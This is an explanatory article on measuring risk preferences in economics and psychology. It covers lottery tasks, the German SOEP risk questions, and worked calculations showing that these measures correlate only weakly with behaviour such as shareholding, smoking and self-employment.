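# Do Risk Preferences Measured in Experiments and Surveys Predict Real-World Behaviour?

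## How is a person's attitude to risk defined and measured?

Risk preference is a person's willingness to accept uncertain outcomes. Economists build it into their models of saving, investment, insurance and job choice. Psychologists treat it as a trait that might explain why some people gamble or take drugs and others don't. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from people's choices between gambles, usually for real money, or from people's answers when asked how willing they are to take risks. The best-known survey question comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), which has re-interviewed a representative sample of households since 1984. Respondents rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2011) compares those ratings with paid lottery choices. Researchers in both fields still dispute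 whether either kind of measure predicts what people do with their own savings, health and careers.

Psychologists and economists define risk somewhat differently. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) describes a risk-taker in psychology as someone drawn to activities that are rewarding but could end in loss or harm. In economics, a risk-taker is someone who accepts a higher variance in returns, even if none of those returns is a loss. A coin flip that pays either 2 or 8 euros is therefore risky to an economist, although nobody can lose by it. Heavy drinking fits the psychological definition, but it isn't obvious what unit to measure its variance in.

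### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a lottery with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff. Economists usually explain it with expected utility theory. A person attaches a utility U(x) to each amount of money x, multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. If each extra euro adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk averse, because losing 50 euros lowers utility more than gaining 50 euros raises it. If every euro adds the same utility, the person is risk neutral and cares only about the average payoff. If each extra euro adds more utility than the one before, the person is risk loving.

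The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the guaranteed amount that a person values as much as playing it. A lottery with a 50% chance of paying 300 euros, and nothing otherwise, has an average payoff of 150 euros. Someone who is indifferent between this lottery and a guaranteed 100 euros has a certainty equivalent of 100 euros, and so is willing to give up 50 euros on average to avoid the risk.

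A certainty equivalent belongs to one lottery, and researchers want a number that they can compare across lotteries and people. For that they have to assume a shape for U. The most widely used family, according to Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, is constant relative risk aversion:

U(x) = x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

Here x is the payoff and ρ (rho) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A positive ρ means risk aversion, zero means neutrality and a negative ρ means a liking for risk. When ρ is 1, the formula divides by zero, so economists use the logarithm of x instead.

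For the person above, indifference means that the utility of 100 euros equals half the utility of 300 euros. (The other half of the lottery pays nothing and adds nothing.) The divisor 1−ρ cancels:

100^(1−ρ) = ½ × 300^(1−ρ)

Dividing both sides by 100^(1−ρ) and doubling gives 3^(1−ρ) = 2, so 1−ρ = ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63, and ρ is about 0.37. A more cautious person with a ρ of 0.5 would accept as little as 75 euros in place of the same lottery.

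"Constant relative" means that multiplying every payoff by the same factor leaves the choice unchanged, because the factor cancels out. If the payoffs grow a hundredfold, this person should also swap a 50% chance of 30,000 euros for a sure 10,000. This is a strong assumption, and Holt and Laury (2002) treated it as a hypothesis to test in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Using a single ρ also fixes by assumption some finer attitudes, such as prudence and temperance, that economists can measure separately.

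Notation varies between papers. Holt and Laury use r for what is ρ here. Crosetto and Filippin (2013), in *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods*, write utility as x^r, so their r equals 1−ρ and a higher r means *less* risk aversion.

### Lottery tasks

The most direct way to find a certainty equivalent is to give the person a list of choices between one fixed lottery and a sure amount that rises with each row. In an example from IZA World of Labor's *Measuring individual risk preferences*, the lottery is a 50% chance of $100 and the sure amounts are $10, $20, $30, $40 and so on. Someone who prefers the lottery to $30 but prefers $40 to the lottery has a certainty equivalent between $30 and $40, which puts ρ between about 0.24 and 0.42. Experimenters usually draw one row at random at the end and pay out the person's choice on it, which gives people a reason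 to treat each row as if it were the only one.

An older procedure, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, does not use the list. The person states the lowest price at which they would sell the lottery, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the drawn price is higher than the stated one, the person sells at the drawn price; if it is lower, they keep the lottery and play it. Overstating the price means sometimes keeping the lottery when they would rather have sold at the drawn price, and understating it means sometimes selling for less than the lottery is worth to them. The person therefore does best by stating their true lowest price, but this takes some thought to see. According to IZA World of Labor, people are used to naming a price as the opening move in a negotiation, which would push their stated values up.

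Holt and Laury replace the sure amount with a second lottery. On each of the task's ten rows, people choose between Option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises in equal steps from one in ten on the first row to certainty on the tenth. Option A's expected payoff is $1.17 higher than B's on the first row and 16 cents higher on the fourth, but 18 cents lower on the fifth. A risk-neutral person therefore picks A four times and then switches to B. Every further choice of A gives up expected money for a narrower spread of payoffs. The last row involves no risk, so anyone who takes the certain $2.00 over the certain $3.85 has probably misunderstood the task.

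| Choices of the safer option A | Implied ρ | Holt and Laury's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | highly risk loving |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | very risk loving |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | risk loving |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | risk neutral |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | slightly risk averse |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | risk averse |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | very risk averse |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | highly risk averse |
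| 9–10 | above 1.37 | stay in bed |

The person with a ρ of 0.37 should choose A five times. Some people switch to B and then go back to A, and no single ρ can account for that. Holt and Laury simply counted the safe choices. Other researchers drop such participants or fit a statistical model that allows for mistakes.

A simpler design fixes the probabilities at 50/50 and varies the prizes. In *Forecasting Risk Attitudes*, Eckel and Grossman asked people to pick one of five options, the first of which was a guaranteed payment. Later versions add a sixth, with the same average payoff as the fifth but a wider spread, to identify people who like risk. The amounts below come from *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk* (Charness, Garcia and colleagues, 2020), and the last column follows from the utility function above.

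| Lottery | Low payoff (50%) | High payoff (50%) | Average | ρ of those who should pick it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €7 | €7 | €7.00 | above 3.46 |
| 2 | €6 | €9 | €7.50 | 1.16 to 3.46 |
| 3 | €5 | €11 | €8.00 | 0.71 to 1.16 |
| 4 | €4 | €13 | €8.50 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| 5 | €3 | €15 | €9.00 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 6 | €0.50 | €17.50 | €9.00 | below 0 |

Because the task is simple, its scale is coarse. The person with a ρ of 0.37 and someone who is almost risk neutral both pick the fifth lottery, though Holt and Laury's list would separate them.

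Gneezy and Potters framed the choice as an investment. In the version that Charness and colleagues ran, each person receives 8 euros and decides how much of it, k, to put into a risky asset. The asset has a 50% chance of returning 2.5 times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. The person ends up with either 8 − k or 8 + 1.5k euros, an average of 8 + 0.25k. Since the average rises with k, a risk-neutral person invests everything, and the amount held back indicates risk aversion. For a person with a ρ of 0.37, the best investment is about 3.56 euros. A risk-loving person would also invest all 8 euros, so the task cannot distinguish risk-loving people from risk-neutral ones.

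In the balloon task, which Lejuez and colleagues introduced in 2002, the participant clicks to pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump adds a few cents to a temporary bank, which the participant can collect at any time but loses if the balloon bursts. In the version used in *Alcohol-induced risk taking on the BART mediates alcohol priming*, participants pumped up 20 balloons, which burst after 64 pumps on average. Suppose that a balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from 1 to 128. The chance of surviving k pumps is then (128 − k)/128, and a risk-neutral person who knew this would stop at 64, while someone with a ρ of 0.37 would stop at about 50. Participants typically do not know the odds, so a low score may reflect a pessimistic guess about when balloons burst as much as a dislike of risk. Crosetto and Filippin stress a second problem, which is that when a balloon bursts, the researcher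 never learns how far the participant meant to go. The usual score is the average number of pumps on the balloons that survived. Crosetto and Filippin's bomb task avoids both problems. The participant decides how many of 100 boxes to collect, knowing that one of them hides a bomb, and finds out only afterwards whether the bomb was in a collected box.

All of this assumes expected utility theory. Under prospect theory, its main rival, people also treat small probabilities as larger than they are and weigh losses more heavily than gains, so a person may refuse a gamble for reasons that have little to do with the curvature of U. Tanaka and colleagues devised a longer task to separate some of these reasons, and Charness and colleagues used two of its lists, with 14 rows each. In one list, the risky option offers a 10% chance of a prize that rises from 13.60 to 340 euros. In the other, the chance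 of winning the rising prize is 70%. Someone who overweights small probabilities will switch to the risky option early in the first list but not in the second, so researchers can estimate both curvature and probability weighting from the two switching points. This task is the most demanding of these for participants.

### Ratings, reports and imagined gambles

Measures without payment are commonly labelled "survey measures", but they come in several types. In a self-rating, people place themselves on a scale of willingness to take risks, either in general, as in the SOEP, or in one area of life such as money or health. In the longer Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), respondents state how likely they would be to do particular things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races, and how risky they think each one is. Researchers can then distinguish people who enjoy danger from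 people who don't perceive it.

Frequency reports record a person's past behaviour, such as how much they drink or how often they gamble. Mata and colleagues distinguish them from self-ratings because frequency reports track specific, observable behaviour. However, they are an awkward choice for testing prediction. If a risk index already counts cigarettes, it will correlate with smoking partly because smoking is included in the index.

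Hypothetical lotteries look just like the paid tasks, except that no money changes hands. A typical example is Cal State Fullerton's *Instructions for Choices between Mixed Gambles*, in which participants read that they will not win or lose anything and should try to imagine that the choice is real. In the classic defence of this method, quoted by Holt and Laury, Kahneman and Tversky argued that people often know how they would act in a real situation and have no special reason to hide it. Hypothetical lotteries also let researchers ask about sums too large for a research budget, or about serious losses that they could hardly impose on volunteers.

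Most economists have not been persuaded by self-ratings. They argue that people can describe themselves however they like without losing money, whereas in an incentivised task, which pays according to the choices made, anyone who wants to appear bold or prudent has to give up money to do so. IZA World of Labor illustrates this with altruism. Many people would rate themselves as generous, but might not act that way if they were handed $100 and asked how much of it should go to charity. Paid choices also produce an estimate of ρ that economists can put straight into a model of saving or insurance, which they cannot do with a rating on a scale from 0 to 10.

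The argument seems weaker for risk than for altruism. People have less reason to lie about risk, because it is less clear which answer makes them look good. Payments guard against lying and carelessness, but they don't help a participant who is confused by the task. The financial penalty for a careless answer can also be tiny. In Holt and Laury's basic version, a risk-neutral person who wrongly picks Option A on the fifth row loses 18 cents on average if that row is drawn for payment. The row has a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, so the expected loss is less than two cents. Holt and Laury acknowledged that drawing a single row probably dilutes the incentives, and gave this as one reason for also running the task at much higher stakes.

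Psychologists came to self-reports largely through studying traits, which they expect to show up across many situations. To build a questionnaire, they try out questions and keep those whose answers correlate with each other and with the behaviour of interest, without using a theory of utility. People with little schooling can answer these questions, which are quick and cheap to ask and can cover drugs or dangerous sports as easily as money. The division between the fields is only a tendency, since psychologists also have a long tradition of laboratory tasks, such as the balloon task, and economists helped make the SOEP question popular.

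### Reliability, validity and the size of a correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. If a task has a reliability of 0.6, 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences and the rest comes from slips, guesses and mood. Researchers often estimate reliability by giving the same people the same measure twice and correlating the results. This test–retest correlation depends on how people score relative to one another, so it would not change if everybody became more cautious by the same amount. It falls if some people change and others don't, so over long intervals a low correlation may reflect real change as well as error.

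A measure can be reliable and still capture the wrong thing. Convergent validity is the degree to which measures meant to capture the same thing correlate, for example whether people who pick safe lotteries also call themselves cautious. Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure correlates with the outcomes it is supposed to predict, such as holding shares. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for people, settings and stakes other than those studied. For example, a lottery task could predict very well how students invest 8 euros in a laboratory but be useless for predicting their parents' pension decisions.

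Most of the evidence consists of correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A negative correlation between the SOEP rating and the number of safe choices indicates that the two measures agree, because a high rating means willingness to take risks and a high number of safe choices means the reverse. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one variable that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variation, 0.3 for 9% and 0.5 for 25%.

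Those percentages can make a correlation seem less useful than it is. A correlation can also be read as how often someone in the upper half on one measure is in the upper half on the other. For two bell-shaped variables, this happens about 53 times in 100 at a correlation of 0.1, 60 at 0.3 and 67 at 0.5, compared with 50 when there is no correlation. A correlation of 0.1 is close to worthless for judging an individual, but an insurer with a million customers might still use it.

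The highest possible correlation is also below 1 for many of the relevant outcomes. Self-employment, for example, is a yes-or-no outcome, and in some samples only about 4% of people are self-employed. Even if those 4% had the highest scores on a bell-shaped measure of risk tolerance, the ordinary correlation would be only about 0.44.

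## What does the German SOEP survey ask, and do the answers match paid lottery choices?

In 2004 the SOEP put its general risk question to 22,019 people in 11,803 households. It interviews the head of each household and every other member over the age of 17. People are asked whether they are "generally a person who is fully prepared to take risks" or try to avoid risks, and they tick a box from 0 ("not at all willing to take risks") to 10 ("very willing to take risks"). The German wording is slightly milder than this translation because it refers to *ein risikobereiter Mensch*, a person willing to take risks, and has no equivalent of "fully".

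The question specifies no amounts, odds or situations. Dohmen and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because respondents can take into account all the risks in their lives, including non-financial ones. But it also makes the answers ambiguous. If two people would accept the same gambles at the same odds, but one believes that accidents, layoffs and stock market crashes are more common, that person may well tick a lower number. This is one reason Dohmen and colleagues then ran an experiment in which everyone faced the same odds.

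Only 72 of the 22,019 respondents skipped the question, so people seem to find it easy to answer. Five more questions use the same scale to ask about driving, financial matters, sports and leisure, career, and health. More people skipped some of these, including 1,349 for driving and 2,051 for career, perhaps because they didn't drive or had retired.

### How the answers vary

Answers to the general question cover the whole scale, and the most common answer is 5. About 7% of people choose 0 and fewer choose 10. The mean is 4.42 and the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, is 2.38.

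| Willingness to take risks | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 4.42 | 4.91 | 3.97 |
| Career | 3.60 | 4.04 | 3.19 |
| Sports and leisure | 3.49 | 3.96 | 3.04 |
| Health | 2.93 | 3.32 | 2.58 |
| Driving | 2.93 | 3.52 | 2.35 |
| Financial matters | 2.41 | 2.88 | 1.96 |

On average, people rate themselves as more willing to take risks in general than in any of the five specific areas. So the general answer can't be a simple average of the other five, and it isn't clear what else people have in mind when they give it. Correlations between the six answers range from 0.46 to 0.61, and a single combined score accounts for about 60% of their variation. Dohmen and colleagues take this as a sign of one underlying trait, with some differences between areas of life. Some of the overlap may come from the format, though, since a person who tends to tick low numbers will do so on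 all six scales.

Men score 0.94 points higher than women on the general question. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman about 61% of the time. The gap shrinks to 0.59 points when Dohmen and colleagues compare men and women of the same age and height, because taller people of both sexes give higher answers and men are taller on average.

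They then added whether each parent had passed the Abitur, the exam that qualifies German pupils for university. About 7% of mothers and 13% of fathers had passed it. The first column below comes from a regression with only these five characteristics. The second comes from one that also includes income, wealth, the respondent's own education, occupation, health, religion and many other characteristics.

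| Difference between two people | Change in answer, five characteristics only | Change in answer, all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 20 years older | −0.68 | −0.40 |
| 10 cm taller | +0.29 | +0.16 |
| Mother has the Abitur | +0.24 | +0.16 |
| Father has the Abitur | +0.29 | +0.04 |

The extra controls barely change the effect of gender, but the effects of age and height fall by more than 40% in the fullest regression. Dohmen and colleagues describe all three results as virtually unchanged. The effect of the father's schooling all but disappears in the same regression. The parents' schooling may still matter, because it could affect people partly through their own education, which the regression holds constant.

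These differences are notable, but gender, age and height together account for only 12% of the variation in answers, and all the controls together for 17%. Two women of the same age and height can easily give answers several points apart.

Dohmen and colleagues interpret the five characteristics as causes, because a person's willingness to take risks can't change their sex, their height or their parents' schooling. Age is harder to interpret, because if cautious people live longer, the old will be more cautious on average even if nobody changes. Data from a single year also can't separate the effect of ageing from the effect of belonging to a particular generation. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues address that question in *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course*. Average answers also change from year to year. SOEP's *Risk Aversion*, the survey's documentation for these questions, gives an average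 of 4.46 in 2008, 3.74 in 2009 and 4.42 in 2010. The drop in 2009, during the recession that followed the financial crisis, is as large as the difference between people 20 years apart in age.

Groups may also use the scale differently, so that a woman and a man who would take the same gambles give themselves different ratings. Another SOEP question spells out the amounts and odds. It asks people how much of a hypothetical 100,000 euros they would invest in an asset that is equally likely to double or to lose half its value. Dohmen and colleagues found similar effects of gender, age and height on these answers, which suggests that the group differences on the scale are not only due to how people use it.

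### The lottery experiment

Dohmen and colleagues ran a paid lottery task with 450 adults outside the main survey, because running it with all 22,000 respondents would have cost too much. Testing students would have been cheap, but would have shown only whether the question works for students. The researchers recruited the 450 adults the way the SOEP finds its respondents, picking 179 voting districts at random and sending one interviewer to each. The interviewer began at a random address, called at every third household and interviewed one person aged 16 or over. SOEP links the experiment to a pretest in 2003, but Dohmen and colleagues date it to June and July 2005.

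Experienced SOEP interviewers questioned people in their homes and typed the answers into a computer. The general risk question was number 19, and the lottery task came after question 104, more than 20 minutes later. If the task had followed immediately, people who had just called themselves cautious might have picked the safe options to be consistent. Dohmen and colleagues cite survey research in which a 20-minute gap was enough to remove such memory effects.

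Each of 20 rows offered participants a choice between a 50% chance of 300 euros and a sure amount, which rose from 0 to 190 euros in steps of 10. When a participant first preferred the sure amount, the interviewer asked whether they would also prefer all the higher ones, and everybody said yes. This saved time and guaranteed a single switching point for each person, but it also meant that the experiment could not reveal confused participants, whereas Holt and Laury's task can.

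At the end, the computer picked one row at random, and each participant had a one-in-seven chance of receiving the payoff from their choice on that row, by cheque in the post. Someone who switched at 100 euros would earn about 21 euros on average, a decent reward for a few minutes of choices, but the incentive on each row was much weaker. Each row had a 1 in 140 chance of determining a payment, so a risk-neutral person who took a sure 100 euros instead of the lottery, which was worth 50 euros more on average, lost only about 36 cents in expectation. Dohmen and colleagues point to earlier evidence that people choose much the same way when only some of them get paid.

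About 78% of participants were risk averse and preferred some sure amount below the lottery's average payoff of 150 euros. About 13% were roughly risk neutral, with 9% first taking the sure amount at 150 euros and 4% at 160. The remaining 9% were risk loving and turned down at least 160 euros to play. Holt and Laury's students split almost the same way at comparable stakes, with 81% risk averse, 13% neutral and 6% risk loving.

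The 450 participants closely resembled the SOEP respondents. About 53% were women and the average age was 48, compared with 52% and 47 in the SOEP. Their average answer to the general risk question was higher, at 4.76 instead of 4.42, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. When Dohmen and colleagues reweighted the participants to match the SOEP's distribution of answers, they got similar results.

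### From the regression to a correlation

Dohmen and colleagues regressed each person's switching point on their answer to the general risk question. In the 2009 working-paper version of their article, the slope is 0.611, with a standard error of 0.123. On average, people who called themselves more willing to take risks required larger sure payments to give up the lottery.

One extra point on the 0-to-10 scale goes with a switching point about 6 euros higher, and the whole scale covers about 61 euros. This holds whether the regression's outcome is the row number or the amount in tens of euros, and it must be one of the two. Dohmen and colleagues label the outcome as the value of the safe option, but it can't be in single euros. The constant is 5.919, so people who answer 0 would value the lottery at about 6 euros and people who answer 10 at about 12, yet 22% of the sample held out for at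 least 150 euros.

SOEP cites the published 2011 article for the same coefficient, which it prints as "β = .61", and says the answers predicted behaviour in the experiment well. The coefficient is a slope, so its size depends on the units. A reader could mistake it for a correlation of 0.61, which would be very strong.

The correlation follows from two other reported numbers. The standard deviation of the participants' answers is 2.54. The regression output also includes a "log sigma" of 1.867, the natural logarithm of the standard deviation of whatever the answers leave unexplained. The calculation, in units of 10 euros, is:

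- Spread that the answers account for: 0.611 × 2.54 ≈ 1.55
- Spread that they leave unexplained: e^1.867 ≈ 6.47
- Share of the variance explained: 1.55² / (1.55² + 6.47²) ≈ 2.4 / 44.3 ≈ 0.054
- Correlation: √0.054 ≈ 0.23

A second calculation does not depend on the units. Dividing the slope by its standard error gives a t-statistic of 4.97. With 450 people, the correlation is approximately t / √(t² + 448), which again comes to 0.23.

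The answers account for about 5% of the variation in lottery choices. The regression predicts that someone who answers 8 will switch about 37 euros later, on average, than someone who answers 2. But people who give the same answer differ from each other by more than that, with a standard deviation of about 65 euros. If those differences follow a bell curve, the person who answered 8 will take more risk in the lottery than the person who answered 2 only about 66% of the time, even though their answers are six points apart. More generally, someone in the upper half on the survey question will be in the upper half on the lottery about 57% of the time.

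### A significant result that explains little

A slope five times its standard error is highly significant, meaning that a result like this would almost never occur by chance if the answers and choices were unrelated. Significance depends on the size of the sample as well as on the strength of the relationship. The standard error of the slope is roughly the unexplained spread divided by the spread of the answers and by the square root of the number of people:

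6.47 / (2.54 × √450) ≈ 0.12

Quadrupling the number of participants would halve the standard error and double the t-statistic, but the correlation would stay at about 0.23 and the answers would still explain about 5% of the variation. With 450 people, a correlation of roughly 0.09 is enough to be significant at the usual 5% level, although it explains less than 1% of the variation. With a sample as large as the full SOEP, 0.013 would be enough.

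The experiment is also too small to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.32, so the true share of variation explained could be between 2% and 10%.

Part of the relationship comes from the characteristics discussed above. If older people both call themselves cautious and choose safe amounts, the two measures will correlate even if neither contains any information beyond a person's age. Controlling for gender, age and height reduces the slope from 0.611 to 0.484. With the full set of controls, which reduces the sample to 383 people, the slope is 0.401, with a standard error of 0.131. The t-statistics imply partial correlations of about 0.18 and 0.16, respectively. Both are clearly above zero, so the question adds some information beyond a person's background. But a researcher who already has detailed background data will gain less from it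 than the slope without controls suggests.

Dohmen and colleagues also checked whether the way people use the table could have produced the result. Participants tended to switch at round amounts, and nobody could report a switching point above 190 euros. The relationship remained highly significant when the researchers grouped the switching points into six broad bands, and when they used a statistical model that allows for the upper limit.

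In the abstract of the paper's first version, from 2005, Dohmen and colleagues called the question "a good predictor of actual risk-taking behavior", which is a stronger claim than these numbers can support. In the abstract of the 2011 article, they wrote more carefully that the experiment "confirms the behavioral validity of this measure". That is fair if validity means that the answers contain information about how people choose when money is at stake. The experiment also partly answers the worry about beliefs. Everyone in it knew the odds, so the ratings can't reflect *only* how dangerous people think the world is. But with a correlation of 0.23, beliefs, self-image and other influences could still affect the answers substantially.

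The survey question is only partly to blame for the 95% of variation in lottery choices that its answers don't explain. When SOEP retested 607 respondents 30 to 49 days later, the correlation between their first and second answers to the general question was only 0.60, which limits how well the answers can predict anything else. The lottery measure is probably noisy too, since it consists of one switching point from one task for each person. The experiment also doesn't establish that the lottery is the better guide to how people behave in the rest of their lives. The SOEP answers correlate with behaviours such as shareholding and smoking, which a person's choice about 300 euros might not predict.

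### Converting an answer into ρ

To use the SOEP answers in an economic model, researchers need a value of ρ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Dohmen and colleagues offer a conversion based on the hypothetical 100,000-euro investment and respondents' wealth. For a person with no wealth, an answer of 0 on the general question corresponds to a ρ of about 2.9, and each additional point lowers ρ by 0.381. Greater wealth raises the estimate. An answer of 8 or more implies that a person with no wealth is slightly risk loving.

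In the paid lottery, people who answer 0 switch at around 50 or 60 euros on average, according to the regression. If they consider the lottery separately from their savings, that implies a ρ of about 0.6, roughly a fifth of the figure from the hypothetical investment. Under constant relative risk aversion, the two figures would be the same. People may be more cautious with 100,000 euros than with 300, or they may answer differently when no money changes hands. Either way, the SOEP answers are better for ranking people by how cautious they are than for assigning each person a value of ρ.

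## Which everyday risks do the SOEP answers predict, and how strongly?

Dohmen and colleagues compared all six SOEP risk questions with four behaviours respondents reported in the survey: holding shares, doing sport, being self-employed and smoking. A household counted as a shareholder if any member owned shares or stock options. Since the head of the household usually answers that question, the researchers used only the heads' risk ratings when analysing shareholding. Sport meant taking part in any sport at least once a month. For self-employment, they left out retired people, people over 66 and anyone else outside the labour force.

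Each combination of question and behaviour had its own regression, which held constant gender, age, height, the parents' schooling and the household's income, wealth and debt. The table shows how much more common each behaviour is when the answer to the general risk question is one standard deviation higher, or about 2.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale. The last column divides this difference by the standard deviation of the yes-or-no outcome, which puts it on roughly the same scale as a correlation.

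| Behaviour | Share of sample | Change per standard deviation (percentage points) | Change relative to base rate | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household holds shares | 34.1% | +2.9 | 9% | 0.06 |
| Does sport | 66.2% | +6.1 | 9% | 0.13 |
| Self-employed | 8.4% | +2.4 | 29% | 0.09 |
| Smokes | 29.4% | +3.7 | 13% | 0.08 |

All four effects are highly significant, as expected with 7,345 to 13,571 people in each regression, but they are small. Among otherwise average people, about 33% of those who answer 7 smoke, compared with about 26% of those who answer 2. The effect on self-employment is similar to the effect on smoking on the correlation scale. It looks much larger relative to its base rate mostly because so few people are self-employed. All four effects are weaker than the link between the same question and the paid lottery choices, where the partial correlation was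 0.16 to 0.18.

The links are weak partly because people smoke or hold shares for many reasons besides their attitude to risk. Some of the behaviours are also better examples of risk-taking than others. Someone who swims once a month counts as active in sport, for example, but doing no sport at all is probably a greater health risk.

### General and specific questions

Each of the other five questions asks about willingness to take risks in one area of life. This table shows the change in each behaviour, in percentage points, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the answer to each question.

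| Question | Shares | Sport | Self-employment | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In general | +2.9 | +6.1 | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| Driving | +2.4 | +3.7 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
| Financial matters | +11.7 | +6.3 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Sports and leisure | +5.2 | +14.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Career | +3.5 | +6.5 | +3.6 | +2.5 |
| Health | +2.3 | +2.9 | +1.2 | +6.0 |

The question about the matching area of life predicts each behaviour best. A score one standard deviation higher on the finance question goes with a 34% higher chance of holding shares, relative to the base rate. For the matching questions on the other behaviours, the figures are 22% for sport, 43% for self-employment and 20% for smoking. The correlations are about 0.25 for shares, 0.30 for sport, and 0.13 for both self-employment and smoking. The matching questions were also the strongest predictors when Dohmen and colleagues put all six questions into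 the same regression.

These numbers are more useful than those for the general question, but the advantage may be partly artificial, because a person who does no sport may rate their willingness to take risks in sport as low for that reason alone.

The general question predicts all four behaviours, which is why Dohmen and colleagues call it the best all-round predictor, but the questions about driving, career and health also predict all four. The career question has a larger effect than the general one on three of the behaviours, and the regressions that use it fit the data better for those three. One of them is self-employment, which a question about career should obviously predict better than a general one. On the other three behaviours, the two questions do about equally well. The better argument for the general question is that nearly everyone can answer it, whereas more than 2,000 people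 skipped the career question.

Answers to the finance question also account for part of the gender gap in shareholding. Women rate their willingness to take financial risks 0.77 points lower than men of the same age and height whose parents had similar schooling. That difference is about a third of a standard deviation and is associated with a shareholding rate about 4 percentage points lower. Among people who give the same answer, women's shareholding rate is still 8.3 percentage points lower than men's. If the finance question measures a cause of shareholding, then willingness to take financial risks explains about a third of the gender gap.

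### One trait or several?

Dohmen and colleagues argue that a single trait underlies the six answers because the answers have correlations of about 0.5 with each other and one combined score accounts for 60% of their variation. This score is the first component of a principal components analysis, which is the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of their variation as possible. All six questions contribute to it about equally. If the answers were unrelated, the first component would capture only about a sixth of the variation, or 17%.

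However, the 60% adds little information beyond the correlations. If every pair of the six answers had correlation r, the first component would capture (1 + 5r)/6 of the variation. The average correlation here is 0.52, which gives 60%.

The smoking results are harder to explain with a single trait. Ratings for finance and health correlate at 0.46. If finance ratings predicted smoking only through what they share with health ratings, a finance rating one standard deviation higher should predict a smoking rate roughly 0.46 × 6.0, or 2.8 percentage points, higher. The estimate is −0.3, with a standard error of 0.4. So the part of the health rating that predicts smoking seems to be mostly specific to health.

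Education could also be hiding a positive link between financial risk-taking and smoking. People with the Abitur rate themselves as more willing to take financial risks, and better-educated people tend to smoke less, but the regressions control only for the parents' education, not the respondent's own. Either way, smoking is a poor substitute for asking people about risk. Dohmen and colleagues make this point because economists without a direct measure of risk attitude had sometimes used smoking instead.

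### The imaginary 100,000 euros

In the SOEP's investment question, people imagine winning 100,000 euros in a lottery and choose whether to invest nothing, 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 or all of it in an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in value. Each euro invested returns 1.25 euros on average, so risk-neutral and risk-loving people would both invest everything, as in Gneezy and Potters' task.

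Dohmen and colleagues report that answers to the investment question predict whether people hold shares, but not whether they smoke or are self-employed. They attribute this to the question's narrow financial framing. It mostly measures how people feel about investments, whereas a broader question lets them consider other kinds of risk as well.

The distribution of the answers may be another reason. *Risk Attitudes of Nascent Entrepreneurs* (Caliendo, Fossen and Kritikos, 2006) reports that, among working-age SOEP respondents, about 55% of employees would invest nothing, 42% would invest between 20,000 and 60,000 euros, and only 2% would invest more. The question can't rank the employees who would invest nothing against each other, because they all give the same answer, and they are more than half of the group.

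It also takes an extreme aversion to risk to invest nothing, at least according to expected utility theory. Someone who invests 20,000 euros ends up with either 120,000 or 90,000. Under constant relative risk aversion, a person with no other wealth would be indifferent between this and keeping the 100,000 if:

½ × 1.2^(1−ρ) + ½ × 0.9^(1−ρ) = 1

The solution is a ρ of about 4.9, apart from ρ = 1, which satisfies the equation for any two payoffs. Only people with a ρ above 4.9 or so should refuse to invest, yet Holt and Laury's "stay in bed" category already starts at 1.37. It seems unlikely that half of German employees are that averse to risk. Some may dislike the thought of losing part of a windfall or not want to bother with investments.

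Caliendo and colleagues' figures fit the finding on self-employment. About 58% of the self-employed would invest nothing, a slightly higher share than among employees. But on the general risk question, 21% of the self-employed answer 8 or higher, compared with only 9% of employees.

### Studies that measured attitude after the choice

Dohmen and colleagues took both the attitudes and the behaviours from the 2004 survey, so they can show that the two are correlated but not which came first. People who are willing to take risks may be more likely to start businesses, or running a business may make people more comfortable with risk. Also, people whose businesses failed have often become employees again by the time of the interview, so the self-employed group consists largely of those who have done well enough to continue.

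The same limitation applies to *Cross-sectional Earnings Risk and Occupational Sorting* (2006), in which Bonin, Dohmen and colleagues asked whether men who are more willing to take risks work in occupations with less predictable pay. They studied about 4,000 full-time employees aged 25 to 55. They predicted each man's monthly earnings from his schooling, experience, time with his employer, region, sector and occupation. They then measured each occupation's earnings risk by how much the unexplained part of earnings varied within it. Some of that variation may reflect talents that the men knew they had, in which case it wasn't much of a risk to them.

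Men in occupations with higher earnings risk are, on average, more willing to take risks. When Bonin and colleagues compared 28 broad occupations, the average answer to the general question accounted for about 20% of the variation in earnings risk (a correlation of 0.45). Across individual men, the answers accounted for only 0.4% (a correlation of about 0.06). The figure for occupations is much larger because averaging cancels out most of the differences between men in the same occupation. It helps describe how occupations differ but is of very little help in guessing which one a particular man works in. When the researchers divided the men into 102 narrower occupations, the 20% fell to about 5%.

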